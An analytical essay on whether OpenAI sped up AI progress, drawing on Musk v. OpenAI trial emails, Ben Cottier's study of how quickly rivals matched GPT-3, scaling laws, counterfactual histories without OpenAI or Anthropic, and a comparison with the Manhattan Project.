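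They were especially afraid of DeepMind, which Google had bought the year before. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought its chance of building a true thinking machine would probably pass 10% within two or three years, though he added that it was far better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them. In September 2017 Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Musk they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and worried that Musk might create one too. By December 2018 Musk put OpenAI's chance of mattering next to Google at 0% unless it changed dramatically. He wrote that humanity's future was in the hands of Demis, according to the trial exhibit listed by The Tech Emails Files. OpenAI blacked out the name when it published the email.

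In April 2026 Musk told the jury much the same story, saying that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent, and "there was no counterbalance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman*, 2026). *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he also said OpenAI existed because Larry Page had called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over machines. This account suited Musk's case because it made him look driven by a mission. OpenAI's lawyer replied that what Musk cared about was winning the AI race with Google. The jury decided only that Musk had sued too late, so it never ruled on either account. But the two sides, who agreed on almost nothing else, both described OpenAI as a response to Google, and the emails from the time support them.

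OpenAI's founders wanted to stop one company from dominating AI, and they immediately had to compete with DeepMind for staff. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had joined. OpenAI responded the next day by raising its founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000.

### How quickly did others match GPT-3?

OpenAI's most important technical bet was on larger models. GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 had 175 billion. If other companies were about to make the same bet, OpenAI was easy to replace.

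The best evidence on this question is a 2022 study in which the researcher Ben Cottier traced the history of nine models, including GPT-3. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* summarises the study.

| Event | Date | Months after GPT-3's publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI finishes training GPT-3 (estimate) | October 2019 | −7 |
| OpenAI publishes GPT-3 | May 2020 | 0 |
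| DeepMind trains Gopher, a better model | December 2020 | 7 |
| Meta publishes OPT-175B, a deliberate copy | May 2022 | 23 |

OpenAI had probably finished training GPT-3 well before it published, so its lead over DeepMind was about fourteen months rather than seven. DeepMind also had help from Geoffrey Irving, who had moved there from OpenAI in October 2019. Irving told Cottier that the work on larger models began soon after he arrived and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* that he brought a memo from OpenAI arguing for large language models. DeepMind was the fastest follower, but it did not develop its large models independently of OpenAI, so its speed makes OpenAI look more replaceable than it was.

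*Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022) estimates when people would have expected a model like GPT-3 if OpenAI hadn't surprised them. The trend in the computing power used for typical models pointed to June 2022, 25 months after GPT-3 actually appeared. Allowing for the fact that some models are always much larger than average gave July 2020, only two months after. A researcher who had trained large models guessed about a year, in an offhand remark. Cottier weighted these answers 30%, 50% and 20%, for an overall estimate of about 11 months, with a 90% range of 5 to 17. The answers differ by almost two years, so the result depends heavily on the weights.

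He also guessed that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on larger models by six months. He thought that if OpenAI had not published its papers, someone else would have found either an equally good model or the principles behind it in about six months. Both guesses have a 90% range of 1 to 18 months.

In Cottier's account of the gap, smaller groups couldn't get enough chips or experienced engineers. He estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million and the whole project about $49 million. Google and DeepMind could easily afford that, and they had the engineers and the data, but he thinks they lacked the insight that such models would be so useful and would improve so predictably with size. OpenAI was first probably because it was willing to spend the money.

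### The case that someone else would have done it

Neither OpenAI nor later developers needed secret knowledge to build a model like GPT-3. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, told Musk in January 2018 that competitors could copy almost any published algorithm immediately. He warned that because OpenAI published its research but lacked the money to compete, it might be helping Google "for free".

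Computing also got cheaper. Meta's final training run for OPT-175B cost about $1.7 million, a seventh of what OpenAI had paid for GPT-3's, largely because newer chips were more efficient. A company that found GPT-3 too expensive in 2020 could have trained a similar model for much less two years later.

Returns on larger models also became predictable. In January 2020 OpenAI researchers published "scaling laws", formulas for how much a language model improves with more parameters, training text and computing power. DeepMind published an improved version in 2022:

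L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

L measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a piece of text), N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, L is about 2.00. A model with only 15 billion parameters reaches the same L if it trains on 1.17 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so the smaller model needs a third of the computing power. The formula doesn't predict which tasks a model will be able to do, but it lets a finance director estimate what a bigger budget would buy, which makes the investment much less risky.

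Google had plenty of money for that investment. Karpathy noted that its parent company had made about $20 billion in profit in 2016. All of GPT-3's computing would have cost 0.25% of that. Google was also already building large models. Its chatbot Meena, the forerunner of LaMDA, took about a third as many operations to train as GPT-3, and Google published it four months before OpenAI published GPT-3. This is evidence against the idea that only OpenAI would have tried to build large models.

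Governments also had reasons to compete. In July 2017 Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and wrote that China would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". Brockman agreed and outlined a path for OpenAI that ended in a government project. China made its plan before GPT-2 existed, so the rivalry between states didn't depend on OpenAI. That rivalry has remained an argument for speed. In September 2026 President Trump warned that tighter safety rules could give China an edge, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026). But a government could want to lead in AI without betting on language models, and the large Chinese models in Cottier's survey all came after GPT-3.

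### Google had the ingredients and didn't use them

Hao draws the opposite conclusion from much of the same history. After GPT-3 came out, Jeff Dean urged Google to pool its scattered computing power and train one giant model, but its leaders didn't adopt the idea until ChatGPT alarmed them. At Meta, researchers who wanted to build large language models had to scrape together their own chips because executives weren't interested. A Chinese AI researcher told her that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for the technology without clearly explaining what it would look like and what it was for. Hao concludes that even in Silicon Valley, only OpenAI was prepared to spend that much on scaling before ChatGPT.

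Microsoft needed persuading too. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, testified that most people at the company had been very sceptical of OpenAI's claims (O'Brien, 2026, *Could anything but profit steer AI?*). Microsoft invested partly because it wanted to compete with Google in AI research. Musk told the court that he was the only person at OpenAI who could get Microsoft's chief executive on the phone (Dawn, *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*). He was clearly exaggerating his role, since Microsoft made its first big investment more than a year after he left the board. Still, OpenAI's computing power depended on a few people persuading a few others.

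The structural case is convincing for models of GPT-3's size, because the methods were public and the cost was falling fast. Hao's evidence concerns whether a company would stake billions on such models or offer them to the public, and the record mostly supports her. Google did not release its chatbots to the public in 2022, even though they were ready. Her argument is weaker over longer periods, because a company can ignore its own researchers for two or three years, but if the cost keeps falling, they can eventually leave and build the models with funding from elsewhere.

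### If OpenAI had never started

OpenAI might have collapsed or remained a minor laboratory if one researcher, Sutskever, had stayed at Google. Google had been offering him a lot of money to stay, and hours before OpenAI's public announcement in December 2015, Musk was still asking whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes".

Without OpenAI, the closest substitute would have been Google, with Sutskever still working there. In 2017 he estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 GPUs, while OpenAI had 600. Google would probably have had a model as good as GPT-3 by 2021 or 2022, given how large its chatbot Meena already was.

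Without OpenAI, a popular chatbot would have taken longer to appear, and a delay of one to four years seems likely. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, or other researchers frustrated by Google's caution, would probably have built a good one by the middle of the decade, using chips that were much cheaper by then. One participant in a forum discussion guessed that the delay would have been three to seven years, because few other organisations were in a position to bet on both scale and RLHF, but that seems too long.

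The weakest assumption is that Google would have behaved as it did. Sutskever might have persuaded its leaders to train a huge model in 2018, which would have meant no delay. Or Google might have been even slower with no OpenAI to copy or fear.

Without OpenAI, the number of competitors would have changed more than the timing of the race. Anthropic's founders would not have met as colleagues there, Microsoft would have had to find another partner, and Musk might have put his AI money into Tesla. Google Brain and DeepMind could still have competed with each other, but their shared owner could have told them to stop.

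### If GPT-2 and GPT-3 had stayed small

According to Hao, Dario Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips in Microsoft's new supercomputer at once. Many researchers at OpenAI doubted that this would work, and some argued for scaling up more gradually. The decision wasn't very close, because Altman, Brockman and Sutskever all supported Amodei. But imagining that OpenAI had chosen the gradual approach requires changing much less of history than imagining that it was never founded.

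Without OpenAI, DeepMind is the lab most likely to have built a model like GPT-3, since Irving and his colleagues there had already started on larger models. Based on Cottier's figures, this might have happened six months to a year later than GPT-3 did. The rest of the world might have waited longer still to hear about it. Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back its GPT-3 paper for four months and that DeepMind held back its Gopher paper for nine. OpenAI also let programmers use GPT-3, and interest took off only when they began posting examples of what it could do on Twitter. DeepMind didn't offer similar access to Gopher.

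If GPT-2 had not existed either, the delay would have been longer, perhaps one to two years. In April 2019 a few OpenAI researchers flew to Seattle to show Bill Gates an enlarged GPT-2. He was the last important sceptic of Microsoft's investment, and the demonstration persuaded him just enough for the deal to go ahead. Without that demonstration, OpenAI might not have had a supercomputer.

This history assumes that DeepMind would have kept going at the same speed without OpenAI's results to encourage it. That is doubtful, because by Irving's account GPT-3 helped win DeepMind over. The history also assumes that OpenAI would have learned nothing from the smaller models it built instead.

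### If Anthropic's founders had stayed

Amodei and his colleagues distrusted Altman too much to stay at OpenAI, so a consistent history in which they stayed has to remove the quarrel too. For example, OpenAI could have refused to let Microsoft block a merger with a safety-minded rival, and Altman could have been open about the terms of the Microsoft deal.

If Anthropic had not been founded, its nearest substitute in 2021 would have been OpenAI itself, with the people who had built GPT-3 still on its staff. GPT-4 would probably have come out no later than it did, and perhaps a little sooner. ChatGPT would probably have come out about three and a half months later, because no rumour about Anthropic would have hurried OpenAI. Some of the money that later went to Anthropic would have gone to other laboratories.

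Anthropic's absence would have had a larger effect in 2025 and 2026, when the company led in coding and its rivals reorganised to catch up. Without that pressure, good coding tools might have arrived some months later. I would not put much weight on this estimate, because a stronger OpenAI might have built them anyway. It is the hardest part to check because the founders' ideas would still have existed inside another company.

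The weakest assumption is that Anthropic's founders would have stayed at OpenAI for good. OpenAI kept losing senior people over power and direction. Musk left its board in 2018, and Sutskever left in 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence. Even if Amodei had been content in 2020, the release of ChatGPT or the next deal with Microsoft could have started a quarrel later, and by then investors would have been much more willing to fund a rival.

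### Is progress limited by computing power or by ideas?

A two-year delay to GPT-3 would not necessarily have delayed AGI by two years, because the effect depends on what is holding AGI back. A participant in the same forum discussion explained this with two deliberately simple models.

In the first scenario, only computing power matters. Suppose the largest training run that companies can normally afford grows tenfold every two years as chips get cheaper, and AGI needs a run a million times larger than the normal one in 2020. Six tenfold steps take twelve years, so AGI arrives in 2032. A company that pays ten times the normal amount in 2020 gets the 2022 model two years early. But its spending doesn't affect the price of chips, so the run needed for AGI still becomes affordable in 2032.

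In the second model, AGI needs six discoveries, each of which builds on the last and takes two years. AGI also arrives in 2032 in this model. If a company makes the first discovery in 2020 instead of 2022 and tells everyone, the other five come two years sooner.

| What limits progress | First big model, without and with the early bet | AGI, without and with the early bet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power | 2022, 2020 | 2032, 2032 |
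| Ideas | 2022, 2020 | 2032, 2030 |

If computing power limits AI progress, OpenAI helped safety researchers by giving them capable models to study years before AGI, but if ideas are the limit, it used up time they needed. The participant accepted that both accounts are false but thought the second was closer to the truth, and so judged OpenAI mostly harmful. Another reader answered that most safety research done before large language models would have been a dead end anyway. On that view, bringing both the models and AGI forward by two years leaves the useful time between them unchanged.

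While he was at OpenAI, Sutskever changed his mind about whether AI progress depended more on ideas or on computing power. In February 2016 he told Musk that AI lacked key ideas and that large clusters of computers were less important. By June 2017 he thought 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. A month later he wrote that several ideas were still missing, but that researchers would find them once they had enough hardware, just as physicists would if they had a big enough particle accelerator. He was asking for more chips at the time, so this deserves a little less weight, but GPT-3 was good evidence for his later view.

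The simple version of the computing model is seriously flawed because it treats budgets as fixed. By the estimates given earlier, training Grok 4 took more than 1,600 times as many operations as training GPT-3 had five years before. Chips did not become nearly that much cheaper, so most of the growth came from companies spending more. If progress depends on how much investors will spend, a company that shows them that spending more works brings forward every later step, much as a discovery does. The main lesson of GPT-3 was that spending more works, and many more people learned it from ChatGPT.

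The acceleration after 2024 also seems to have come from the training method behind reasoning models. DeepSeek published a comparable model four months after OpenAI's first one, but it already knew that OpenAI had succeeded.

OpenAI's early bets probably brought AGI closer, though by less than they brought chatbots forward. Without OpenAI, chip makers would still have kept improving their products, and companies that started later could have used the better hardware to catch up faster. Paul Christiano guessed that about half of any speed-up later disappears. If that also holds over several years, AGI would arrive six months to two years later in a world without OpenAI. This estimate is rough because his guess was about much smaller changes.

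### The atomic bomb

In the same May 2015 email, Altman asked Musk whether they should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". Scholars of AI policy often make the same comparison. The start of the atomic bomb projects is a good test of whether a dangerous technology arrives no matter who builds it first.

The early history of the atomic bomb supports the view that a race was inevitable. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938. The physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues abroad not to publish measurements that would show whether a chain reaction was possible, but a group in Paris published theirs in April 1939. Within days, scientists in Germany wrote to their government about nuclear explosives. Britain, the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan all began research over the next few years.

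Yet only one country built a bomb during the war. Many physicists had assumed that a bomb would need tonnes of uranium. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees working in Britain, calculated that about a kilogram of one rare form might be enough, and the British later passed this conclusion to the Americans. Germany had excellent physicists and a supply of uranium, but in 1942 its army decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. Germany was a little like Google before ChatGPT, in that it had most of what it needed but was not convinced enough to pay for the rest. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, with the help of stolen American designs, so without the Manhattan Project the first bomb would probably have come at least several years later.

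AI development differs from the Manhattan Project in how it can be funded. An unfinished atomic bomb was useless, so the United States had to spend about $2 billion before it got anything in return, and only a government at war would do that. AI models that fall short of AGI can already write software and answer customers' questions. Each model helps pay for the next, so no one has to commit at the start to funding the whole path to AGI. This makes an AI developer much easier to replace than the Manhattan Project was. Another difference is that physicists could calculate roughly how much uranium they needed, but nobody knows how much computing power AGI will take.

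The parallel with the atomic bomb works better for the founders' fears. Szilard and others pushed for an American bomb because they feared a German one. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb, but the work went on, and Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist known to have left the project for that reason. OpenAI's founders feared that Google would race ahead alone. In 2020, Google's leaders were turning down their own researchers' requests to build and release bigger models, but by then OpenAI had a billion-dollar investor and was used to competing.
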